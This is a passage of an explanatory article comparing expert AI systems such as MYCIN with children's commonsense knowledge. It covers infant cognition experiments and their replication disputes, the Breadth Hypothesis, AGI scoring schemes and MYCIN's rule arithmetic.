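# The gap between expert-level domain models and everyday commonsense knowledge in AI

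## Expert knowledge, everyday knowledge and what young children know

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have often reached expert level in one narrow field while lacking a young child's knowledge of objects, materials, living things and people. An early example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on blood infections and scored about as well as experts in bacterial disease. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), the computer scientist John McCarthy observed that MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death.

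A four-year-old cannot name an antibiotic, but she expects milk to run across the table when a cup tips over, looks for the biscuits in the cupboard where her father put them, and can tell that the cat is after the butter. She may also ask when the dead goldfish is coming back. Her question is mistaken, but it shows that she has some idea of death, which MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics, did not have.

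MYCIN's store of facts and rules about infections is a domain model, meaning a system's representation of one bounded field. People have also built domain models of electric circuits and protein shapes. Commonsense science is the knowledge of physics, materials, weather and living things that children acquire before school or early in it. It is mostly qualitative, meaning that it doesn't involve numbers. For example, people know that water in a heated kettle will eventually boil, and that an overfilled kettle may spill over, without knowing exactly when or how (Ullman, Spelke and colleagues, *Mind Games*). Children also have an everyday understanding of what other people want, see and believe, which psychologists call theory of mind.

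Most of the systems that people now compare with children are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers rather than hand-written rules. Developers train it to predict text, and usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes in images or video. Researchers compare these systems with each other and with people using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same items. That group may be children or adults, and much confusion about AI and "what any child knows" comes from not checking which.

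### How psychologists question a baby

Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists measure how long they look, usually with a method called violation of expectation. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used it in a famous experiment published in 1985. Five-month-old infants sat in front of a small stage on which a hinged screen swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. In this first phase, called habituation, the experimenters repeated the movement until the infants grew bored and their looking time dropped well below its starting level.

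Then the experimenters stood a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped where the box would block it. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the whole half circle, as if the box were not there. The infants looked longer at the impossible event. It repeated the motion that had already bored them, so infants who merely liked new movements should have looked longer at the possible event. The experimenters concluded that the infants still represented the box when they could no longer see it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had put that ability at eight months or later, because younger infants do not lift a cloth to find a toy underneath.

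The violation-of-expectation method infers what infants expect from how long they look. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Violation of expectation technique* describes the underlying assumption that infants who are aware of a principle will look longer at an event that breaks it. In *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) count over 35 years of work built on this assumption, covering physical, psychological, biological, numerical and linguistic expectations in children's first three years.

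However, infants look longer for more than one reason. They sometimes prefer a familiar sight to a new one, particularly when they have not finished taking it in. In the drawbridge experiment, that preference would also make infants look longer at the full swing, even if they were not thinking about the box. *ManyBabies 5*, a project to test when infants switch from preferring the familiar to preferring the new, stated before data collection that the causes of these preferences are poorly understood. Paulus (2022) goes further and argues that researchers should stop using violation of expectation. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend it as an important and valid tool for studying what infants know before they can speak.

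One looking-time result with one set of props is weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger when many variations of an experiment point the same way, or when the surprise shows up in something other than looking. Stahl and Feigenson (2017) reported in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* that young children also learn better after an event that violates their expectations, which would be odd if the long looks reflected only the visual pattern. By these standards, the findings about solid objects are fairly well supported, but some of the findings about minds are not.

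### Objects, liquids and containers

By about twelve months, and in several cases much earlier, infants are sensitive to regularities in how objects behave. *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, by Moore, Oakes and colleagues, lists these regularities: objects continue to exist behind a screen, cannot occupy the same space as each other, change their motion only on contact, fall under gravity, and follow predictable paths. Three-month-olds who watch a hand lift the top of an object made of two different-looking parts expect the whole object to rise, but do not expect the floor to rise with it.

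This learning is most clearly gradual in the case of support, where Ullman and colleagues describe a sequence of stages. At first, infants seem to expect an object to stay put if it touches a support anywhere. Later they consider whether the object rests on top of the support or only touches its side, and then how much of its base is in contact. They don't consider the object's shape until about twelve and a half months, when they begin to expect an L-shaped block to topple if most of its weight hangs over the edge. Younger infants treat the L as if it were a full rectangle and expect it to stay.

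Infants also distinguish solid objects from substances such as liquids and sand. They expect a liquid, but not a rigid object, to pour through holes in a barrier and to split and rejoin. They extend some of these expectations to sand, but they often lose track of a pile of sand hidden behind a screen when they would keep track of a similar-looking solid object. They also treat containers as a separate category. If a ball goes behind a box and the box then moves, the ball should stay where it was, but if the ball goes into the box, it should move with the box. Even young infants tell these two events apart, although they look much alike when the ball disappears.

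Infants' knowledge of objects has odd gaps. In one experiment, a toy duck comes out from one side of a wide screen and goes back, then a toy truck does the same on the other side, and the screen drops to reveal only one toy. One-year-olds show surprise that the second toy is missing. Ten-month-olds do not, even though they can easily tell a duck from a truck when both are in view. Yet four-month-olds succeed at a version with two narrow screens separated by a gap, where position alone shows that there must be two objects. Ullman and colleagues suggest that infants track a rough physical body through space and largely ignore its detailed appearance, much as a video game engine calculates collisions with simple boxes while displaying detailed figures. Other accounts compete with this hypothesis.

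Psychologists also disagree about where these expectations come from. According to the core knowledge hypothesis, infants start life with a few specialised systems for objects, agents, number and space. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says it is still controversial how far infants learn principles such as solidity and permanence from experience. The ages at which abilities appear are also uncertain. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) charted infant milestones for a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, and advised readers to imagine error bars on both the ages and the chart's divisions between abilities.

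### Agents with goals

Infants expect hands to behave differently from balls. In an experiment Amanda Woodward published in 1998, infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys switched places, the hand sometimes reached for the same toy in its new position and sometimes repeated the old movement, which now led to the other toy. Infants in the second half of their first year looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy, even though the movement was familiar. They had apparently understood that the original reach was aimed at a particular toy. Infants also look longer when an agent acts irrationally, for example by taking a detour when nothing is in the way. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2015) organise such findings under two principles: infants expect agents to act consistently with their goals, and to do so efficiently.

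A more ambitious claim, that infants prefer characters who help others to those who hinder them, is now in doubt. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden figure struggling up a hill, with one character pushing it up and another pushing it down. When offered both characters, most six- and ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Many people took this as the beginning of moral judgement. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same experiment to a common plan, repeated the study on a large scale. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results, which are evidence against the preference. The effect may be weaker than first estimated, may appear later in childhood, or may not exist.

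This is not a reason to doubt that infants understand goals. The hill study measured which toy infants grabbed, and an infant could see that someone is trying to climb a hill without liking those who help. It is safe to say that infants recognize simple goals during their first year, and that nobody has reliably shown that they prefer helpers.

### Growing and dying

Children acquire knowledge of living things later, and researchers study it mostly by talking to children, so the dispute over looking time hardly affects this work. Preschool children generally expect a puppy to get bigger as it ages and a cup to stay the same size, and they connect food with growth and strength. Their concept of death develops in stages. Many understand by about five that the dead do not come back, but they usually grasp during the early school years that every living thing must die and that death happens because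 the body stops working.

Children take a long time to learn which things are alive. Young children often say that the sun or the wind is alive because it seems to move by itself, and that a tree is not alive because it does not. They also hold inconsistent ideas. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) mentions children who believe both that the body turns food into energy and that food travels more or less intact into cavities inside them. A single child may insist that all birds fly, that a penguin is a bird, and that penguins cannot fly.

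### Other people's false beliefs

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In its best-known version, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. To answer correctly, the child must set aside her own knowledge that the marble is in the box and reason from what Sally believes. The experimenter also asks where the marble was at first and where it is now, to rule out forgetting as the cause of a wrong answer. Most three-year-olds point to the box, and most children start to answer correctly at about four or five.

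In a variant, the child opens a sweets packet, finds pencils inside, and has to say what a friend who has not looked will think is in it.

The task needs language and some self-control, so a younger child might understand false beliefs and still fail. From 2005 onwards, several teams reported such early understanding, based on where infants looked. Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person searched in a place that did not match her false belief. In *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*, Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) used an eye tracker to record where 25-month-olds looked before an actor moved. The children looked towards the place where she would reach if she acted on her false belief. Buttelmann (2014) suggests that the gap of two years or more between these results and the classic ones may be due to method, since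 the older tests require an explicit spoken judgement and the newer ones rely on looking.

The early results have not held up well. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) tried to build on the looking-time findings with 18-month-olds and could not reproduce them. Their infants seemed to have no clear prediction about what a person with a false belief would do. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original films. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, and two of the original authors took part. Even on the simpler trials, only about half of the children looked to the right place. If toddlers do not predict the action when prediction should be easy, the experiment cannot show what they make of false beliefs.

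*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest attempt so far, a ManyBabies study that began with an easier question, whether people's glances differ when an agent knows something and when the agent is ignorant of it. The glances of 703 adults differed, but those of 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not differ as the team had predicted, even though toddlers in the pilot studies had anticipated simple goal-directed actions. The study did not test false belief, and the researchers leave open whether the toddlers lacked the ability or merely failed to show it on this task.

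It is well established that children pass the spoken task at age four or five, but psychologists dispute what younger children understand. Powell and colleagues offer a plausible middle position, that 18-month-olds keep track of who knows what but do not represent the content of a mistaken belief. Anyone who writes that an AI system has, or lacks, "the theory of mind of a toddler" is therefore comparing it with an ability that psychologists have not agreed how to describe.

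### Wide and shallow

Children's expectations about falling are useful but often wrong. When a ball drops into the top of an opaque, curving tube, two-year-olds tend to search directly below the opening, as if things could only fall straight down, even after repeated failures. Around 1990, Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer interviewed American schoolchildren, some of whom had learned that the Earth is round and reconciled this with the flat ground outside by imagining that people live on a level surface inside a hollow ball. Other psychologists have objected that open questions and drawing tasks encourage such theories, and that children show more knowledge when they choose between ready-made answers. Even if so, these children had not understood the Earth as astronomers do just from learning that it is "round".

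Adults also make mistakes about everyday physics. When asked to draw the path of a ball leaving a spiral tube, many people, including physics students, continue the curve, although the ball leaves in a straight line. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, such errors largely disappear when people watch realistic moving scenes instead of judging sketches. Someone can catch a ball but draw its path wrongly, so how much everyday physics a person or machine appears to know depends heavily on which kind of task the test uses.

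Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people know much less than they think about how everyday things work. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation without gaps. Next they tried to answer a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could answer, read an expert's account, and rated their understanding again.

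People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. This drop is known as the illusion of explanatory depth, and later researchers used the original data to estimate it at roughly half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta. Their written explanations also lacked detail, and Keil reports that people may give only one or two correct components for cylinder locks, flush toilets and bicycles.

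One explanation, from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. This fits daily life, where people who ask "How does this work?" usually want to know how to use something. Training does little to correct the confusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite work in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, but not their ability to explain everyday matters such as WiFi.

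Keil concludes from this that everyday understanding would be hopeless as a stand-alone theory of how the world works. It serves people well because they need only a coarse sense of what kind of thing they are dealing with, and can turn to someone who knows more. In Keil's experiments, even young children have some sense of which subjects leave room for real expertise. A fair test of common sense would therefore check whether someone knows what happens if you shut the door with the key inside, rather than how the pins in the lock line up. The four-year-old's advantage over MYCIN lies in how many situations she can say something sensible about, and very little in how accurate or detailed she is about any one of them.

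### The claim, and what has changed by 2026

Ullman and colleagues wrote in 2017 that AI was still far from a human baby's understanding of physical scenes. A year later, Gunning called machine reasoning "narrow and highly specialized" in every recent application. In 2022, Moore and colleagues opened by stating that AI systems do not exhibit human-like common sense.

As of December 2026, these sentences need revising. Much of the gap has closed where the questions and answers are in text, but a large part of it remained in picture and video tests published in 2026. To be useful, a claim comparing "AI" with "children" now has to specify the kind of system and the kind of test.

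A comparison between a model and people also needs to specify which people. Infant experiments mostly measure group averages, such as how many seconds longer infants looked at one event than at another. Even when an experiment finds a difference, many individual infants do not show it. A benchmark measures the percentage of items a system got right, often beside the score of adults who understood the instructions and pressed a button. If a model scores 70 per cent on a set of impossible videos and adults score 95, the model does worse than adults. The scores do not show whether it does worse than a baby, because nobody has tested babies in that form.

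The narrower claim still holds that a system can perform at expert level in one domain with almost no grasp of everyday situations. How well a particular system grasps them has to be measured, in a specified medium and against people of a specified age.

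## How breadth differs from depth, and how each is measured

Depth is how detailed, accurate and far-reaching a system's inferences are within one domain. Breadth is how wide a range of everyday situations it can represent and reason about. Giving a program good models of infections, circuits, plants and every other domain would not be enough to achieve breadth, because ordinary situations mix domains, and a program can model each domain well without modeling how they affect each other.

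### Hayes's four demands

In 1978 the computer scientist Patrick Hayes proposed that AI researchers write down, in logic or something like it, what ordinary people know about the physical world. Few did, but his four requirements for such a theory are still a good way to distinguish breadth from depth.

Hayes wanted the theory to be thorough, covering the whole range of everyday physical phenomena. He also wanted fidelity, a reasonable amount of detail. A theory containing only the statement that liquids flow downhill covers liquids but cannot explain why a wet table stays wet. He wanted a fairly high density, which is the ratio of facts to concepts. In a formal theory, a word like "string" means only what the facts about it specify. If the only fact about string is that it is thin, the word could just as easily mean a needle. Its meaning becomes more specific with the added facts that string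 pulls but does not push, goes slack, can be knotted, and stops holding when cut. Finally, Hayes wanted uniformity, a common formal framework for the whole theory.

Fidelity and density concern depth, while thoroughness and uniformity concern breadth. Uniformity is the easiest to overlook. Suppose one team writes a theory of liquids that treats time as continuous, and another writes a theory of containers that treats time as a series of numbered steps. Even if both are excellent and together cover taps and bathtubs, nobody can use them to work out when a bath will overflow until someone reconciles the two kinds of time.

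### The staked plant

In 1998, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who has long worked on commonsense physics, gave an example of a small job that involves many domains. A gardener has a valuable plant with a long, delicate stem. To protect it from the wind, she pushes a stake into the ground beside it and ties the stem to the stake with string.

Almost anyone can see why this works. The wind would bend the stem until it snapped, but the string stops it from bending far, the stake holds the string, and the ground holds the stake. This explanation involves moving air, a flexible stem, a stiff stake, limp string, and soil that a stake can be pushed into and that then holds it in place. It also involves a living thing, which may die if its stem breaks, and a gardener who wants it to live.

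Davis then asks what would happen if the details changed. The stake might only stand on the ground, be much shorter than the plant, or be made of string too. The gardener might tie the string to the plant but not to the stake, or use a cobweb instead of string. The plant might grow out of rock. Most people can answer without having seen these cases before. A programmer could store an explanation of the normal case in advance, but there are too many variants for that, so Davis treats the ability to handle them as the better sign of understanding. The answers need hardly any numbers, since it is enough to know that the string is "much longer" than the gap between plant and stake.

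That last variant shows why separate expert programs would struggle. If the string is too long, the stem can bend past its breaking point before the string tightens. A botanical program might store the breaking point, and a program about cords might calculate the slack, but nothing would prompt either program to compare the two. Twenty domains form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Most of those combinations will never matter, but nobody can list in advance the ones that will.

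John McCarthy made a similar point in 1987 with the example of a horse at a children's birthday party. Many people know about horses and about birthday parties but have never connected the two. If someone proposes giving the children rides, these people can still work out that the horse has to suit the children's ages, that some children may be frightened, and that children waiting for a turn will need something to do.

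### The Breadth Hypothesis

By the late 1980s, engineers had built thousands of expert systems, programs like MYCIN that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) explained why connecting hundreds of them did not produce broad competence.

Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example of a program that schedules machines in a factory. Its builders include what scheduling needs and simplify the rest, so they may treat a milling machine's base plate as a solid slab of metal. If somebody then accidentally drills a hole through the plate, a person can see that the machine is still fine for large parts but that small ones might fall through. The program has only one level of detail and cannot switch to a finer one. Expert systems seldom share the same simplifications, so connecting many of them takes more and more knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum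 thought this connecting knowledge would amount to nearly everything that people assume everyone else knows.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis holds that, to perform intelligently in unexpected situations, a problem solver often has to fall back on increasingly general knowledge or draw an analogy with specific knowledge from a distant domain. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit starts with general electronics. If that fails, she may think of the current as water and look for leaks or breaks, then switch the device off and on, then shake it. These methods get weaker as they get more general, but they give her something to try when her specialist knowledge is not enough. Lenat and Feigenbaum contrast her with a program for diagnosing skin diseases, which might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots has measles.

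Depth is no less important under this hypothesis. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that most of a system's power at a difficult task comes from knowledge specific to that task, and that there is often little of it. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules make a program competent at many useful tasks, and that doubling that number takes it much of the way to expert level. They put all everyday knowledge at about a million entries.

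They also admitted that the evidence was thinner for breadth than for specific knowledge. Much of the evidence for breadth came from language. To understand "The box is in the pen" and "The ink is in the pen", a reader has to know how big boxes and pens are. Such sentences show that reading draws on everyday knowledge, but they give much less support to the claim about distant analogies.

McCarthy agreed that expert systems needed common sense but doubted that adding entries could always supply it. A system's ontology is the list of kinds of things and relations it can represent. MYCIN's ontology did not include events occurring in time, so the program could not plan. McCarthy asked whether extra rules could fix this or whether the program needed rewriting. He guessed that it needed a new foundation, but that the old rules could be moved to it more or less intact.

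Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher of computing, made a more basic objection in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He thought Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone from broad intuitions about knowledge to a detailed plan for building a system without answering the hard questions in between. One of these is how the meaning of a statement depends on who uses it, where and for what purpose. An encyclopedia can describe how to stake a plant without any record of its own location or the current time, but a gardener needs to know both to find a particular plant and tie it up before tonight's storm.

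Brachman and Levesque (2021) raise a related objection from engineering practice in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*. They define common sense as the ability to use ordinary, experience-based knowledge effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals. In their view, a program that draws correct conclusions whenever a user feeds it facts is a kind of calculator, because the user supplies the goal and decides when to ask. People mostly follow routines and turn to common sense when something unusual interrupts them. Brachman and Levesque complain that AI researchers have hardly studied what triggers that switch, or how a person then picks out the relevant memory.

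These are strong objections to the idea that common sense only requires a large enough store of facts, but they do little to weaken the hypothesis that intelligent behaviour often requires breadth. The hypothesis also does not depend on how a system gets its knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum believed that people would have to enter the first large store by hand, as Lenat's Cyc project was doing, and they listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the field's vain wishes. Language models, which are large neural networks trained on text, have since acquired very broad knowledge, so the hypothesis has held up better than their belief in manual entry.

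### Scoring generality

Most attempts to measure breadth now come from people trying to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places systems on a grid. The rows show performance, which the paper equates with depth. A "competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system reaches the 90th, an "exceptional" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The columns show generality, or breadth, which is either narrow or general. In 2023 the protein-folding program AlphaFold was superhuman and narrow, while ChatGPT was general but on the lowest AI level, "emerging".

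To reach a level in the general column, a system has to meet that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. It can do so and still have large gaps, and someone has to decide what counts as a task. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous rating would need a standard set of tasks, which did not exist. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), offer five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to treating generality as binary. Their objection seems right, since a system that handles forty kinds of everyday situation is broader than one that handles four, even if neither is general.

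François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, rejected counting mastered tasks as a measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can produce skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new tasks were. His test, ARC, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet intended the puzzles to need little beyond the core knowledge that psychologists attribute to infants, such as an understanding of objects and small numbers.

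Efficient learning would help a system deal with something it had never encountered, such as a plant that grows out of rock. But a system could learn new grid puzzles quickly and still not know that you can't push an object with a string. Chollet's measure is about how readily a system could become broader, and measuring how broad it already is requires a separate test.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues adapted the tests that psychologists give to people. They define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide cognition into ten domains worth ten points each.

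| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |

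The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the figures describe systems that are now old.

Everyday knowledge has no domain of its own in this scheme. Common sense is worth 2 of the 100 points, as part of general knowledge, and is tested with questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Both models got full marks for it. Theory of mind is worth another 2 points, under reasoning, so a system could lose every point for both and still score 96. Judging whether a video is physically plausible comes under visual perception, where GPT-5 got 2 points out of 4.

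Psychologists settled the list of domains beforehand, so nobody can choose a favourable subset after seeing the results. However, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that breadth here means coverage of several domains, and that the definition does not require a system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. Chollet wanted to measure this kind of transfer.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a stricter procedure in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Researchers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The tasks would cover ten mental faculties, and researchers would report what percentage of the adults the system beats on each one. Two of the faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine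 the others by design, which brings the test closer to situations like the staked plant. So far Burnell and colleagues have published only made-up profiles to illustrate the method. Because the sample includes only adults, the test also wouldn't show how a system compares with a four-year-old.

The research group Epoch AI fits a single scale of "general capability" to scores from 41 existing benchmarks. Epoch gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and expects the model to score 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch can estimate which benchmarks are harder by comparing models tested on several of the same benchmarks, without ranking them by hand.

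Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* splits the index by domain. It keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and recalculates each model's capability using only one domain's benchmarks. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The split covers mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, so it can show that a model is better at mathematics than at programming, but it has no separate score for everyday physics or for understanding people.

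### What an average hides

Suppose two systems take tests in four domains. Profile A is 95, 95, 10, 10 and profile B is 55, 55, 50, 50. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of 1/score, and low scores reduce it even more than they reduce the geometric mean.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
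|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Geometric mean | 30.8 | 52.4 |
| Harmonic mean | 18.1 | 52.4 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 50 |

The arithmetic mean can be the same for a specialist and an all-rounder, because a five-point gain in any domain raises it by 1.25. In profile A, the same gain raises the geometric mean by 3.3 in a weak domain but by only 0.4 in a strong one.

The geometric mean hides expertise. A system that scored 31 in all four domains would slightly beat profile A, although it would be weak in all of them and A would be more useful to anyone who needs advice in one of A's strong domains. Both means also depend on how the test's designers divide knowledge into domains. If they split one of A's strong domains into three, and A scores 95 in each, its arithmetic mean rises from 52.5 to 66.7 even though the system hasn't changed.

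Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied these means to the Hendrycks profiles, arguing that strength in one faculty should not make up for the absence of another. GPT-5 scored 58 on the arithmetic mean (Fourati's figures differ slightly from those above), 16 on the geometric mean and 0 on the harmonic mean. GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that zero with a tiny positive number. The published 16 matches a replacement value of one millionth of full marks. With one hundredth, the same calculation gives about 39, and testing GPT-5 cannot settle which value to use.

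Fourati's preferred measure averages over a family of means, from harmonic to arithmetic, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. He supports this measure by citing GPT-5's scores of about 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of Chollet's test. The percentages are fairly close, but this is weak evidence because they are on different scales. Newer models have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-2.

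Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about relying on their own total score. A system with 90 points but none for storing memories would in effect have amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. This is better, but it can still miss failures that appear only when a task combines domains. A system might score 95 on plants, soil and string without having been tested on a stake standing loose on the ground.

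### Whether scores rise together

A single number loses less information if a system that is good in one domain is usually good in the others. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in a model's initial training, which means that larger training runs have tended to improve many abilities at once.

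The tendency has exceptions. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten domain scores rose by one to seven points, while speed and both kinds of long-term memory did not change. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own domain. Epoch AI's domain scores cannot be used to tell whether mathematics has improved faster than other abilities over the years, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

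Scores in two domains can also be strongly correlated while the gap between them grows. If three successive models scored 60, 80 and 95 in mathematics, and 5, 10 and 15 on videos of everyday physics, the two sets of scores would rise together, and a model's mathematics score would help to predict its video score. Yet the gap between the two would grow from 55 points to 80.

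## How a narrow expert system works and where it breaks

MYCIN reached expert level with very little knowledge. When its developers stopped adding to it in 1978, it had about 450 rules and another 1,000 or so facts in tables. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its two main parts, which other expert systems also had. The knowledge base held what specialists had told the developers about infections, and the inference engine applied that knowledge to a particular patient.

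MYCIN needed so few rules because its developers had chosen a problem with tight limits. The program chose causes from a fixed list of 120 organisms. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the project's closing account, recommends this kind of program for problems with a predefined list of answers, a bounded vocabulary, and a "snapshot" of data that the program interprets once. Each of these limits saves work. The developers didn't have to write rules for inventing hypotheses, because the list was fixed, or for how a patient changes from hour to hour, because the program interpreted only a snapshot. They could put nearly all their effort into telling one infection from another.

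### Questions with expected answers

MYCIN learned about a patient by asking the doctor questions, usually 50 or 60 of them. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) describes ten kinds of thing the program could ask about, such as the patient, a culture grown in the laboratory, an organism found in that culture, or a drug. The program could record 65 properties of these things, each with a range of expected answers. For example, fever was recorded as yes or no, and an organism's identity had to come from a list of organisms.

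If the doctor typed something else, MYCIN looked for a synonym in its dictionary and then for a spelling mistake. If neither helped, it reported that it did not recognise the answer, showed examples and asked again. The developers also worded questions to keep the answers simple. If MYCIN had asked for the patient's diagnosis, a doctor might have replied "a meningeal inflammation that is probably of infectious origin", which the program would have had to interpret. Instead it asked whether there was evidence of meningitis, and the doctor typed yes or no.

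People did the hard work of describing a patient in MYCIN's terms. They had to notice a stiff neck, decide that it mattered, take a sample and look at it under a microscope.

MYCIN chose its questions by reasoning backwards from a goal, a method called backward chaining. To recommend a treatment, it first had to establish whether any organism needed treating. Under one rule, that depended on whether the organism was causing significant disease. Under another, an organism was probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. MYCIN had no rule for working out where a sample came from, so it asked the doctor.

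### How the rules add up

One of MYCIN's rules applies when an organism's identity is uncertain. If the organism is rod-shaped, grows in air and is gram-negative (it does not keep the dye in a standard laboratory stain), the rule concludes with a strength of 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (disproved) to +1 (established). Doctors could also attach certainty factors to their answers. Suppose MYCIN has a certainty of 1.0 for the stain, 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for growth in air. It takes the lowest of these, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions hold, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.8. The rule contributes the result, 0.48, in favour of the Enterobacteriaceae.

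Often several rules support the same conclusion. If one contributes a and another contributes b, and both are positive, MYCIN combines them as

a + b(1 − a).

If two rules contribute 0.6 and 0.4, their combined support is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first rule falls 0.4 short of certainty, and the second closes 40 per cent of that gap. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never goes above 1.

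This formula was convenient, but it let many weak rules combine into a high score. Ten rules that each contribute only 0.1 combine to give 0.65, and ten that each contribute 0.3 give 0.97. If all ten rules rest on the same observation, MYCIN counts that observation ten times. The developers had to watch for such overlaps when they wrote the rules, because the program did not check for them during a consultation.

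Evidence against a conclusion caused a different problem, which *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains. MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the total for a conclusion to 0.999, and a single opposing rule of 0.8 would cut the result to 0.199. MYCIN ignored anything at or below 0.2, so one opposing rule could cancel all the supporting ones. The developers later divided the result by 1 minus the smaller of the two totals, which here gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99.

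MYCIN's certainty factors were never true probabilities. Some also reflected how dangerous it would be to miss an organism. *Pseudomonas*, for example, got extra weight in patients with burns because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, later recommended replacing certainty factors with a method based on probability theory, which avoids many of their limitations. MYCIN's rough arithmetic was accurate enough for its task because it only needed to pick out a group of likely organisms to treat, and small changes to the numbers rarely affected which organisms were included.

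### MYCIN against the physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases. The researchers gave the same written summaries to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student. The comparison also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

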